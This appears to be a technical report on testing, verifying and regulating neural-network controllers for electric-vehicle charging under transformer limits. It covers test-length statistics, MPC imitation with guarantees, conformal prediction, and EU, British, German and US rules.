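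- the share of days with an overload and the number of overloaded intervals
- the size of the overloads in kW, as a percentage of the limit and in kWh per day
- how long each overload lasts without a break
- the worst single interval and the conditions that led to it
- how much energy the worst-served drivers received
- all of these results for each training run

At the 42 kW site, Round-Robin overloaded the transformer in 154 quarter-hours spread over 49 days, an average of about three on each of those days. The count does not show whether the overloads were consecutive, although three in a row heat the transformer more than three separate ones. A 15-minute average can also hide a shorter peak.

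Any tolerance for overloads should be set as a percentage of the equipment's rating. Ignoring overloads below 10 kW would allow an excess of up to 24% at the 42 kW site, but only 1.3–10.5% at the transformers in the district. The measurements should also cover each phase of a three-phase supply. In the Caltech garage, 26 of the 54 chargers connect to one pair of phases and 14 to each of the other two pairs, so one phase can carry too much current while the total load is within the limit.

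For drivers, a low percentile of satisfaction is more informative than the mean. In the district, Round-Robin's average satisfaction was 0.959, but the worst-served 5% of cars scored 0.780 or less. Results for each training run matter because an average can hide a single bad network, as the peaks in Pilát's smoothing experiment suggest. Researchers who pick the best of several networks need to test it on fresh days, since it may have scored best by chance on the days they used to choose it.

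### Where the test days come from

Many of the charging studies use EV2Gym, an open-source simulator. It generates arrivals, stays and battery levels from Dutch charging data for homes, workplaces and public sites, and draws car models in proportion to Dutch sales. It can also save a day's arrivals and replay them with another controller. The simulator records transformer overloads instead of preventing them, so it can be used to test whether a controller avoids them. The 2024 version does not calculate voltages.

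EV2Gym's forecasts of household load and solar power may make MPC perform better than it would with real forecasts. EV2Gym creates them by adding random errors to the true values, so they are right on average. Real forecasts can be too low for a whole evening, for example when the weather turns colder than expected.

The Caltech project instead offers recorded sessions in ACN-Data, which includes the drivers' estimates, their actual departure times, the energy each car received and charging rates every four seconds. From May to September 2018, the garage's 54 chargers served 10,415 sessions. By 2020, the dataset contained more than 66,000 sessions from Caltech and similar sites, according to *ACN-Sim* (2020), which describes the simulator built around the data. Researchers can also apply to test algorithms on the real chargers through ACN-Live.

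SustainGym turns the Caltech simulator into a standard test for reinforcement learning, with fixed definitions of what the controller observes and controls. Orfanoudakis and colleagues note that it adds little to the simulation. The test is part of a wider collection of energy problems, which *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) describes as a test of learning under constraints such as storage dynamics and carbon emissions.

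Recorded days preserve coincidences that a simulator can miss. If a simulator draws each arrival independently from typical patterns, it will almost never produce an afternoon when snow sends everyone home early. But the records are limited and reflect particular drivers' habits. Most Caltech drivers arrive between 07:00 and 10:00, so their sessions are poor test data for a residential street in the evening.

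### How many clean days are enough

Suppose a controller overloads the transformer on a share p of all days. The chance that n independent test days are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, a clean test rules out any rate for which this chance is below 5%. The highest remaining rate satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

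| Clean independent days | Highest rate not ruled out | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 11 days a year |
| 365 | 0.8% | 3 days a year |
| 3,650 | 0.08% | 3 days in ten years |
| 11,000 | 0.027% | 1 day in ten years |

A hundred days without an overload, a common test length in these studies, are therefore compatible with overloads on 3% of days. Showing that overloads happen on fewer than one day in ten years takes about 11,000 days without one, or 30 years. If a single overload occurs during the test, the test must last about 17,000 days.

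The 600-port controller that Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues trained takes 2.3 milliseconds per decision, so it could make all its decisions for 11,000 simulated days in about 40 minutes, not counting the simulator's own computing time. But the test's result would apply only to days like the simulated ones. No charging site has records covering 11,000 days, or about 30 years, and neighbouring days in a site's records are not fully independent because they share weather, holidays and many of the same drivers.

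Running several networks on the same days doesn't solve this problem. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues tested five networks on the same 100 days, which gives 500 results but not 500 independent days. Suppose every network overloads the transformer on the same 1% of days and never on the others. A sample of 100 days has a 37% chance of including none of those days. All 500 results would then show no overload, and the formula with n = 500 would put the rate below 0.6%, although the true rate is 1%. A sample of 500 different days would have only a 0.7% chance of missing all the overload days.

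The repeated runs also help estimate how often training produces a bad network, although five runs are few for this purpose too. If all five networks are good, the exact formula with n = 5 still gives an upper bound of 45% on the share of training runs that produce a bad one.

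## What can be proved about a neural charging controller

Simulation tests a controller only in the situations that arise during the simulated days. Formal verification proves a statement about a trained network for every input within a stated range. For a network as small as Pilát's, an engineer can compute the highest possible command exactly. But this does not prove that fifty such controllers together will stay within a transformer's limit. The methods that give guarantees for a whole system need assumptions that often do not hold at charging sites.

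### The highest command a network can give

The engineer first chooses a range for each input. Together, the ranges might cover all situations between 17:00 and 21:00 in which a car has at least six hours left and needs at most half of what its charger could deliver in that time. A solver then searches these ranges for the inputs that give the highest command. If that command is 1.2 kW, the network never exceeds 1.2 kW in any of those situations.

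The hidden units make this search difficult. Pilát's are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x), so they pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. A mixed-integer program, an optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, can describe this exactly. If x lies between −2 and 3, the unit's output z follows from a binary variable b, which is 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

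z ≥ 0

z ≥ x

z ≤ 3b

z ≤ x + 2(1 − b)

With b = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force z = x. With b = 0, the first and third force z = 0. The solver can't choose the wrong b, because b = 1 has no solution when x is negative and b = 0 has none when x is positive.

Once every b has a value, the network is linear and its highest output is easy to find. Pilát's smaller network has 5 ReLUs, which gives at most 2⁵ = 32 cases. The larger one has 50, which gives up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. A solver can avoid trying them all by computing a quick upper bound for a large group of cases and discarding the group if that bound is below a command it has already found. The sigmoid at the network's output needs no binary variables because it always rises with its input, so the engineer can maximise that input instead.

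The calculated upper limit can be too high if the program treats related inputs as independent. Pilát's network takes the current time as a sine and a cosine, and a solver that varies them separately will also search pairs of values that match no real time. The limit is still valid but may be too high to be useful.

### What verification has achieved in power systems

*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) applies this encoding to networks that classify the state of a transmission grid as safe or unsafe. The calculation is the same for a charging controller. The table shows solving times on a laptop, before and after the researchers set 80% of the network's weights to zero and retrained it. A bus is a connection point in the grid.

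| Grid and question | Hidden units | All weights | 80% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses, region around one sample | 3 layers of 50 | 5.5 s on average | 0.3 s on average |
| 9 buses, safe region around zero load | 3 layers of 50 | 473 s | 2.1 s |
| 162 buses, unsafe region around zero generation | 4 layers of 100 | no answer after 50 minutes | 22 s |

Pilát's larger network has a third as many hidden units as the smallest of these, so computing an exact answer should take seconds or minutes. Removing weights reduced accuracy only slightly, by 0.5 percentage points on the 9-bus grid.

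The 162-bus grid also shows how much it matters to account for relationships between inputs. The researchers computed how far generation could rise from zero before the network first classified a state as safe. The true figure was 66.2% of the permitted range. The solver returned 59.4% when generation and demand could differ, and 65.2% when the program required them to match.

Larger networks need a different approach. The verifier α,β-CROWN encloses each unit's output between two straight lines, which quickly gives a guaranteed range for the network's output. If that range is too wide, the verifier splits the problem into smaller parts and repeats the calculation. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these parts at once (Li, Zhong and colleagues, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, 2026). The tool can also analyse a controller together with a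 model of the system over several steps. However, within a time limit it may answer "unknown" instead of "true" or "false" (*Toward AI Trustworthiness*, 2026).

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) applies this verifier to networks that predict the cheapest way to run a grid within its limits. The networks had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 units, and the grids had 57 to 793 buses. The table compares the largest excess over a generator's power limit in 5,000 test cases with the upper bound on that excess that the verifier proved. Both are given as multiples of a reference power.

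| Grid and training | Largest excess in tests | Guaranteed upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 57 buses, ordinary training | 0.10 | 68.89 |
| 57 buses, training with verification | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 793 buses, ordinary training | 0.75 | 3,820 |
| 793 buses, training with verification | 0.76 | 4.66 |

The true worst case for the ordinary 793-bus network lies somewhere between 0.75 and 3,820, a range too wide to be useful to an operator. Giraud and colleagues attribute such large values mainly to loose bounds and to their time limits of 100 to 300 seconds. Penalising the guaranteed limit during training lowered that limit to 4.66 but did not reduce the largest excess in the tests, and training took 42% longer. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the network becoming easier to verify.

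### Fifty controllers behind one transformer

Each charger in Pilát's simulation can deliver up to 3 kW, and his clamp forces a controller to command the full 3 kW whenever a car has only just enough time left to charge. The highest command over all situations is therefore 3 kW, and no solver is needed to find it. If other load is 60 kW and all fifty drivers enter an urgent request at once, the total load is 60 + 50 × 3 = 210 kW. Every controller is working as designed, and none has information about the other requests.

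This worst case is unlikely. In Pilát's test month, the load peaked at 168.7 kW even when every car charged at full speed on arrival. But a proof about the network cannot establish how often urgent requests coincide, because that depends on the drivers.

A proof for a narrower range of situations helps only if the operator can limit how many cars fall outside it. Suppose verification shows that no car draws more than 1.2 kW unless its request is urgent. With u urgent cars, the load is at most

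60 + 3u + 1.2 × (50 − u) = 120 + 1.8u kW

A 150 kW transformer is then safe with up to 16 urgent cars. The operator would need some reason to believe there will never be more, such as a rule that drivers must book urgent charging in advance.

Without communication, only a fixed cap on each car's charging power can guarantee that the total stays within the limit for all requests. All the controllers might reach their caps at once, so the caps must add up to no more than the lowest headroom. With a 110 kW limit and 60 kW of other load, the headroom is 50 kW, and each of fifty cars gets at most 1 kW. A car that needs 12 kWh in eight hours then leaves 4 kWh short, even if the other 49 chargers are empty. The cap must also override Pilát's clamp.

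Communication makes the caps less wasteful. If a meter at the transformer broadcasts the headroom, each car's share can grow at night. If the chargers also report whether they are in use, ten connected cars can each charge at 3 kW. Such reports reduce the privacy that Pilát wanted to protect, although a count for the whole street reveals much less.

Research on voltage control has found a similar trade-off. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents neural controllers whose design guarantees that the system remains stable. Controllers that exchange data need less restrictive constraints than those that use only local measurements. The guarantee covers stability but not a shared power limit.

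### Copying an MPC that allows for errors

A network that copies an MPC can inherit the MPC's guarantees if the copying error is small enough. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, proceed as follows:

1. Choose the largest copying error to allow, and design an MPC that stays within all limits even if every command is wrong by that much.
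2. Train a network on the MPC's decisions.
3. Simulate many runs under the network and compare its command with the MPC's at every step.
4. Accept the network if the error stays small enough in a sufficient share of runs. Otherwise, train it again.

At a site with 20 cars and a 42 kW transformer, an allowed error of 0.1 kW per car adds up to 2 kW, so the MPC plans with 40 kW. It also has to leave spare power for cars that have fallen behind. A car that charges 0.1 kW too slowly for 15 minutes ends up 0.025 kWh short, and the MPC includes that energy in its next plan. If there is always enough spare power to deliver it, only the error from the last interval remains when the car leaves.

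Hertneck and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables and one command, the coolant flow. The allowed error was about 0.25% of the command's range. Training used 1.6 million examples, and the error stayed within the allowed range in 99.87% of 34,980 test runs. They then applied Hoeffding's inequality, which holds with confidence 1 − δ for p independent runs:

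true share of good runs ≥ observed share − √(ln(2/δ) / 2p)

With δ = 0.01, this gives 0.9987 − 0.0087 = 0.99. So, with 99% confidence, the network stays within its limits in at least 99% of runs that start like the tested ones. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core PC.

A failure rate of 1% would amount to nearly four days a year at a charging site, though exceeding the allowed error doesn't always cause an overload. Hoeffding's inequality is also very cautious when failures are rare. A more exact formula in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) would put the failure rate below 0.2% for the same test results.

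Hose and colleagues object that it can be hard to keep the error within one small bound in every situation when the system is large, and that some chance of a faulty command always remains. Their method therefore checks each plan during operation instead.

Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, replace the test runs with a bound that holds everywhere:

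largest error ≤ largest error on the training data + (L₁ + L₂) × d

Here d is the greatest distance from any possible state to the nearest training example. L₁ and L₂ limit how quickly the MPC's and the network's commands can change with the state. When n numbers describe the state, halving d takes about 2ⁿ times as many examples. For the researchers' simulated pendulum, n is 2, so it takes about four times as many. Twenty cars, each with an energy need and a departure time, give n = 40, so it takes about a trillion times as many.

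For a small site, a mixed-integer program could find the largest error exactly. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) encodes the network and the MPC in one program, and a solver searches for the state in which they differ most. The program can also include a clamp like Pilát's, because two ReLUs can reproduce it. The method needs an MPC with a linear model and a single best plan for every state. A simple battery model is linear, and Pilát's smoothing term would make the best plan unique. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn tested the method on a power converter, which has far fewer state variables than a car park.

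### What these guarantees require of the site

The allowed error has to cover mistakes in the model as well as in the copy. *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019), which applies the approach of Hertneck and colleagues to a robot arm, subtracts the model's error from the total and leaves the rest for copying. If charger losses and changes in household load can use up 1.5 kW of the 2 kW margin, 0.5 kW remains for 20 cars, so each command must be accurate to 0.025 kW.

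A new arrival can add 11 kW, far more than any such margin, so the MPC has to plan for every arrival that the operator wants the guarantee to cover, such as car B in the earlier example. It also can't use hindsight, because the proof compares the network with an expert that has the same inputs.

When a charger switches between zero and a minimum current, a tiny change in a car's energy need can change the MPC's command from 0 to 4.2 kW. No finite L₁ describes such a jump, so the bound by Alsmeier and colleagues no longer applies. A network that smooths out the jump will also make large errors near it.

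Steering a vehicle is an easier case than charging because the same few variables always describe the vehicle's state, whereas the number of variables at a charging site changes whenever someone plugs in. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) reports experiments on a vehicle with a certified copy of a steering MPC.

### Conformal prediction and changing arrivals

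Conformal prediction uses past forecast errors to set a margin that a new error will stay within with a known probability, however good or bad the forecast is. Suppose an operator forecasts household load for 99 evenings and each evening records the largest amount by which the real load exceeded the forecast. The operator takes the 95th smallest of these 99 errors as the margin. The next evening's error then has at least a 95% probability of staying within that margin.

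That still leaves about 18 evenings a year when the load can exceed the margin. To reduce this to one evening in ten years, the operator would need data from about 3,650 past evenings, and the margin would be the largest error among them. The probability is also an average over all kinds of evening, so the margin may fail much more often in cold weather.

The guarantee assumes that the past samples and the new one are exchangeable (*Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, 2026). This means that the new evening could equally well have occurred anywhere among the earlier ones. Caltech's switch from free to paid charging broke this assumption for arrivals, because no session after the fee was introduced could have come from the period before it.

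*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) shows that if the new conditions differ from the old ones by at most ρ, the guaranteed probability falls from 1 − α to 1 − α − ρ. Here ρ is the total variation, the most by which the probability of any event can change. If one evening in ten now belongs to a kind that never occurred before, ρ is 0.1 and a 95% guarantee falls to 85%. Very strict guarantees weaken the most in proportion, since a ρ of only 0.01 raises the limit from one bad evening in ten years to almost four a year.

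Several methods try to fix this. One, listed in *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025), reweights past data to match the new conditions. Another continuously updates the margin, increasing it after errors and reducing it when the forecast is accurate. But *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that this adaptive method generally fails to give probabilistic guarantees for control. If the margin grows only after a transformer is overloaded, it grows too late to prevent the first overload.

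A controller can also invalidate its own margin if its actions lead to states that were rare in the data used to set it. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) considers this problem. At a charging site, for example, a wider margin slows charging and leaves more cars behind schedule later in the evening. Household load hardly depends on the controller's actions, so conformal prediction suits forecasts of that load better than forecasts of the cars' energy needs.

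### Proving the projection instead

The proof that scaling keeps the total within the headroom takes one line, because scaling reduces any larger total to exactly the headroom. The proof holds for any number of cars and after retraining, whereas an engineer must verify a network again each time its weights change.

The engineer still has to check the program that does the scaling. It must round down to the charger's current steps, handle cars that feed power back, and reject a network output that isn't a valid number, since an ordinary comparison can fail to catch one. This means checking a short piece of code instead of the network's roughly 1,100 weights. Verifying the network would not protect against a faulty meter either, because that proof also assumes the inputs are correct.

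Voltage is harder to protect this way. Giraud and colleagues note that an operator can clamp a generator's setting directly, but not the resulting voltages and line flows, so those need stronger guarantees. For the same reason, verifying a charging controller could be more useful for voltage than for a transformer limit.

It could also check the service to drivers, for example by proving that the network never gives less than 2 kW to a car with little time left. Proving that a schedule is close to the cheapest is harder. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) explains that this requires solving one optimisation problem inside another. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) adds that a network's worst-case performance is often orders of magnitude worse than its average, and argues that verification is too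 pessimistic for deciding which networks to use. For a charging site with a transformer limit, it makes more sense to prove that the projection is correct and to measure cost and service in tests.

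## Evidence and rules before use on a public grid

A proof that the projection is correct covers only one short piece of code. Before an operator uses a neural controller to charge cars on a public grid, someone also has to show that the meters, chargers and staff around it work as the proof assumes. The law adds conditions that differ between countries. Operators have little experience to guide them, because no charging controller trained by imitation appears to be in service on a public grid.

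### What is in use today

Centrally scheduled home charging is already an ordinary consumer product. Ghahtarani and colleagues give two examples, DREEV in France and Intelligent Octopus Go in Britain. Drivers enter a departure time and the charge they need, and the company chooses when the car charges. On Intelligent Octopus Go, all charging scheduled this way costs the same low rate, so drivers don't have to watch prices.

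These services show that some drivers will let a company choose when their cars charge. They also collect the departure times that public chargers usually lack. But they are not evidence for imitation learning. Ghahtarani and colleagues cite them as examples of central scheduling. They tested their DAgger-trained network only in computer experiments. Companies rarely publish their scheduling algorithms, so an imitation-trained network could be in use without the public knowing.

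At workplaces, the best-documented method is the MPC that has run at Caltech since 2018. Li and Sun say that real charging sites widely use such methods because learned controllers are likely to perform much worse when drivers change their habits. Their examples are the garages at Caltech and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, so this is weak evidence about the wider industry. Mueller and colleagues describe a similar reluctance in home energy management, where many advanced methods are more than ten years old but few have reached mass-produced systems. They blame complexity, which is a drawback of MPC as well as neural networks.

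The 48-day experiment by Ruddick and colleagues is the closest thing to a field trial of learned charging control, although it used heaters in place of cars. The energy costs of the simple rules, the decision tree and an MPC were within 0.6% of each other, while those of the controller that was still learning by reinforcement were 25.5% higher. None of the four controllers had learned by imitation. The researchers learned a lot about their safety layer, but the results give an operator little reason to expect savings from learned control.

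### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The European Union's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* explains that these systems are classed as high-risk because a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity.

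The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed the definition of a safety component and the timetable. A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Software used solely for optimisation, efficiency or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The duties for this class do not apply until 2 December 2027.

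Whether a charging controller belongs in the class depends largely on whether something else protects the transformer from overload. Suppose a neural network picks the cheapest hours and a separate program scales down any commands that exceed the headroom. If the network fails, cars may leave undercharged, but the transformer stays within its limit, so the network is probably not a safety component. It probably becomes one if the operator removes the scaling and relies on the network to prevent dangerous overloads.

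A transformer that only ages faster is a harder case, because the new definition mentions property but the clause that brings optimisation software back into the class mentions only health and safety. A supplier also can't settle the question by calling its product an optimiser. According to the recitals to the EU's amending regulation, the supplier determines the intended purpose, but the clause on dangerous failures applies whatever that purpose is.

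The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) support this reading by directing assessors to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page places grid optimisation through demand forecasts outside the high-risk class because separate systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes a forecast of grid imbalances whose errors could affect stability, on the grounds that the link to any harm is indirect. A charging controller has a more direct link to harm because it sets the load.

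The draft guidelines also limit the class to systems used by organisations that a member state has designated as critical. The list of eligible organisations includes network operators, electricity suppliers and companies that offer demand response or aggregation, but not the owner of an office car park. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, before the July amendments, so its final position may differ.

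The Act lets a supplier argue that a system in a listed class poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. A controller that predicts when a particular driver will leave might be profiling that driver, because the draft defines profiling to include predictions about a person's behaviour or movements.

The duties include risk management, data quality control, technical documentation and record keeping, according to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*. The supplier must also run a quality management system and assess the product's conformity. Controllers already in use on 2 December 2027 are exempt from these duties until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

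Suppliers do not yet have a full set of official standards to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that is kept up to date, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by 21 October 2026. The Act itself sets no figure for acceptable overloads, so a supplier could complete all the paperwork and still have to decide how safe the controller needs to be.

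### Chargers and load controllers in Great Britain

British rules apply to the charger and to the company that controls it, whatever method is used to set the charging schedule. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require chargers sold for private use at homes and workplaces to exchange data over a network and to change the rate or timing of charging in response to signals. Most of the rules took effect on 30 June 2022, and the security requirements followed on 30 December, according to the government's *Electric vehicle smart charging* page.

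Each charger comes with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 08:00–11:00 and 16:00–22:00. Under the 2021 regulations, the owner can accept, change or remove these hours. The charger also waits for a random time of up to ten minutes before switching on or off. An operator can remotely raise the maximum to thirty minutes, and the user can override the delay. *The future is smart*, a summary by the law firm CMS, says the random delay reduces the risk to grid stability when many chargers switch together.

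Suppose 100 chargers of 7 kW are all due to start at 22:00. With the default delay, the load climbs to 700 kW over ten minutes instead of jumping there at once. It still reaches 700 kW, so the delay does not protect the transformer. If the delay also applies to commands to slow down, it could prolong an overload by up to ten minutes. An engineer should test whether it does on the chargers the site will use.

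The regulations also require a charger that loses its connection to remain able to charge a car, which rules out the simplest fallback of stopping. At the site with 20 chargers and a 42 kW transformer, the chargers would together draw 84 kW even at the minimum three-phase setting. A controller on the site, wired to the chargers, avoids this problem because it can keep sharing the power between them when the internet connection fails.

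Schedule 1 of the regulations adds security requirements, such as those for passwords and software. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces all these requirements, and its *Electric vehicle smart charge points regulations* explains the action it can take against companies that break them.

A second set of rules will cover the companies that send the signals. The proposed licence applies to those that control the flow of electricity into or out of private electric cars and smart home appliances (CMS, *Smart Secure Electricity System (SSES) Programme*). If Parliament approves the regulations, applications will open in March 2027 and companies will need the licence from March 2028, according to *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) by DESNZ, the British energy ministry. In its earlier consultation, *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES)* (2025), the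 ministry had planned to open applications by the end of 2026.

That consultation proposed financial and operational resilience requirements for every licence holder. Load controllers would also have to meet cybersecurity requirements and follow certain industry codes, while companies that sell flexibility services to households would have consumer protection duties. Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026), published on 7 August, sets out how the energy regulator will run the scheme. DESNZ's *SSES Licensing consultation* response describes the regime as covering domestic-scale appliances, so the rules will probably matter more for home charging than for large public stations.

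### Germany's guaranteed minimum power

Section 14a of Germany's Energy Industry Act lets the network operator temporarily reduce the power of private chargers, heat pumps and home batteries if the local grid would otherwise be at risk of overload. The Federal Network Agency's rules for these reductions, in force since January 2024, cover new devices above 4.2 kW but not public chargers. Owners pay lower network charges in return, and the operator can't refuse or delay a connection because the grid lacks capacity.

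The operator must leave each device at least 4.2 kW, roughly the minimum setting of a three-phase charger. With the 17 kW of headroom in the earlier example, four houses with one charger each are guaranteed 16.8 kW in total, which just fits. A fifth charger raises the guaranteed total to 21 kW, which puts the transformer 4 kW over its limit even though the operator has reduced every charger as far as the rules allow.

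The guaranteed total grows more slowly if one energy management system controls several chargers behind a single connection. For n chargers it is

4.2 + (n − 1) × g × 4.2 kW

The factor g falls from 0.8 for two devices to 0.45 for nine or more, so twenty chargers keep 40.1 kW instead of 84 kW. A neural controller can divide this power among the cars, but the program that applies the network operator's cap must run after the controller.

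### Electrical codes and federal guidance in the United States

American rules on load management mainly protect a building's own wiring. The National Electrical Code, which states and cities adopt in different editions, lets an installer size a feeder for the highest load that an energy management system permits, rather than for all the chargers at full power. The 2023 edition requires the system to stop the current if it malfunctions and restricts who may change the settings. UL, a standards and testing organisation, has standards for this equipment, including UL 916 for energy management equipment and UL 3141 for power control systems.

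Twenty 11 kW chargers could share a 42 kW feeder if the equipment is approved. But the code does not apply to the utility's own transformer, which may also supply other buildings. The utility has to set the transformer's limit itself, usually through its connection terms.

Federal guidance on AI is advisory and addresses larger operators. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the high-voltage grid but has no authority over local distribution. Its 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations concerns control rooms. A Department of Energy assessment of AI in critical energy infrastructure, published the same year, lists extrapolation beyond the training data among the ways AI can fail by accident. A charging controller could fail this way when cars arrive in patterns that its training data did not cover.

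The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries issued principles for AI in industrial control systems in December 2025. The agencies recommend human oversight and a way for the equipment to keep operating safely if the AI fails. A design with an independent limit and a fallback controller fits this advice, but the agencies do not specify an acceptable number of overloads or a test length.

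### The claim for one site

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The law does not set the figures, so the case must include them. The site with 20 chargers behind a 42 kW transformer can serve as an example.

The case starts with a claim that someone could prove wrong. "The controller avoids overload" is too vague, because a transformer tolerates some overloads well and others badly. The loading guide IEC 60076-7 gives a more useful measure. For ordinary insulation paper, the rate of ageing relative to normal is

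V = 2^((θ − 98)/6)

where θ is the temperature of the hottest part of the winding in °C. The rate doubles with every 6 degrees. At 110 °C, the paper ages four times as fast as normal, and at 86 °C only a quarter as fast. A day with two hours at 110 °C and 22 hours at 86 °C uses up 2 × 4 + 22 × 0.25 = 13.5 hours of normal life. If the two hours are at 122 °C, the day uses up 37.5 hours.

The claim could therefore be that the transformer winding never exceeds 120 °C, the guide's limit for normal cyclic loading, and that its insulating paper never ages by more than 24 hours in a day. An operator without a thermal model can use a stricter limit on power, in kW. A second claim should cover the drivers, because a controller that never charged any cars would satisfy the first. It could be, for example, that 95% of cars leave with at least 95% of the energy promised.

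Next, the case lists the conditions under which the claims hold. At this site, these might be at most 20 chargers of 11 kW each, other load of up to 33 kW, a transformer limit between 20 and 42 kW, and meter data no more than a minute old. If any condition fails, the fallback takes over. A sixth heat pump in the building could push the other load past 33 kW, so the case should also name the person who checks for such changes.

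### Hazards and tests

For each hazard, the case names a protection that works without the neural network and a test that shows it working.

| Hazard | Protection | Test on site |
|---|---|---|
| The meter for other load reads too low | Separate relay at the transformer | Feed in a false reading and check that the relay trips |
| A charger ignores a command to slow down | Local controller disconnects it | Block the command while the charger runs at full power |
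| A demand-response message gets lost | Lower default limit | Start an event and cut the connection |
| An update installs a faulty network | Scaling in a program that the update can't change | Install a network that always requests full power |

The last test replaces the trained network with one that always requests full power. If the transformer stays within its limit, its protection from overload doesn't depend on what the trained network has learned. Arrival patterns unlike those in the training data can then leave drivers short of energy, but they can't cause the network to overload the transformer.

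This means the tests on unfamiliar arrivals mainly measure how well drivers are served. The engineer might simulate a concert that fills all the ports within fifteen minutes, a snowy day when everyone leaves early, or the first evening after a power cut. The engineer should also run each simulated day with Round-Robin plus scaling and with the hindsight optimum. If both serve drivers much better than the network does, the network needs more training. If even the optimum leaves many cars short of charge, the operator has promised more than the site can deliver.

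Engineers should also run these days in the simulator with scaling switched off and count how often the network exceeds the limit, because a network that relies on scaling has no margin when a meter or charger fails.

### Advice before control

After the simulations, the trained network receives live data and calculates commands while the existing controller continues to charge the cars. This trial reveals faulty meters, late messages and cars that draw less power than expected. European law allows for such trials, since the Digital Omnibus keeps a route for testing high-risk systems in real conditions before they go on sale.

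A good result in this period can be misleading, though. In the earlier example with 100 cars, one network always outputs 1.8 kW instead of 2 kW. While the network only advises, the existing controller keeps every car on schedule, so the network seems to be off by just 0.2 kW at every step. The energy shortfall it would cause if it were in control never builds up, so the 340 kW peak in the last hour doesn't occur.

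The engineer can correct for this by keeping a simulated battery for each real car. The simulation uses the car's actual arrival and departure times but adds only the energy that the network would have delivered. Any shortfall then builds up in the simulation, and the resulting peak appears there instead of at the real transformer. The simulation doesn't show how drivers would react to slower charging, for example by plugging in earlier or choosing another site.

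A full year of advice covers every season but is far too short to rule out rare overloads by counting days without one. It is better used to check the assumptions behind the independent protection.

### Staged expansion and later changes

The network can then take control in stages small enough that a complete failure of the protection would do little harm. At the 42 kW site, the first stage could be two chargers with a fixed cap of 4.2 kW each. Outside demand-response events, their combined load would have stayed within the headroom on every test day, even if both the network and the scaling had failed. Later stages can add chargers and raise the caps once the relay and scaling have passed on-site tests.

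When the operator expands to other streets, it should choose sites that differ from the first. Ten similar office car parks add less evidence than one office, one residential street and one shopping centre. The operator must also include several sites on the same larger feeder, because controllers that behave well alone can still synchronise.

During operation, an unusually high daily number of corrections by the scaling program is an early warning and should trigger a check. The operator should set the threshold from the trial's own records, because corrections cluster on busy evenings. For example, if the program corrected the network in two quarter-hours a day on average during the trial, and corrections were independent, a day with eight or more would occur only about once in 900 days. Clustering would make such days more common.

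A retrained network should count as a new controller, because even training runs on identical data can produce controllers with very different peak loads. Each new version should pass all the earlier tests, run in advisory mode for a few weeks, and then start controlling charging at a few sites. The operator should keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

Suppliers have a legal reason to write down the retraining rules early. For a high-risk system, the AI Act does not treat a change as a substantial modification if the supplier planned it at the first conformity assessment and described it in the documentation. An unplanned redesign may require a new assessment, and could also end the exemption for controllers in use before December 2027.

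The fallback also needs regular testing. Staff could disconnect the neural controller once a month during the evening peak, when a mistake in the fallback settings is most likely to show, rather than at 03:00, when few cars are plugged in and almost any settings would pass.

### Who answers for a failure

Four companies may share one charging site, and each controls something that the others depend on.

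| Party | What it should answer for |
|---|---|
| Charger maker | The charger follows commands, and enters a safe state when they stop |
| Software supplier | The network, the scaling program and their updates |
| Charging operator | Site settings, meters, monitoring and the promises made to drivers |
| Network operator | The correct transformer limit and notice of any change to it |

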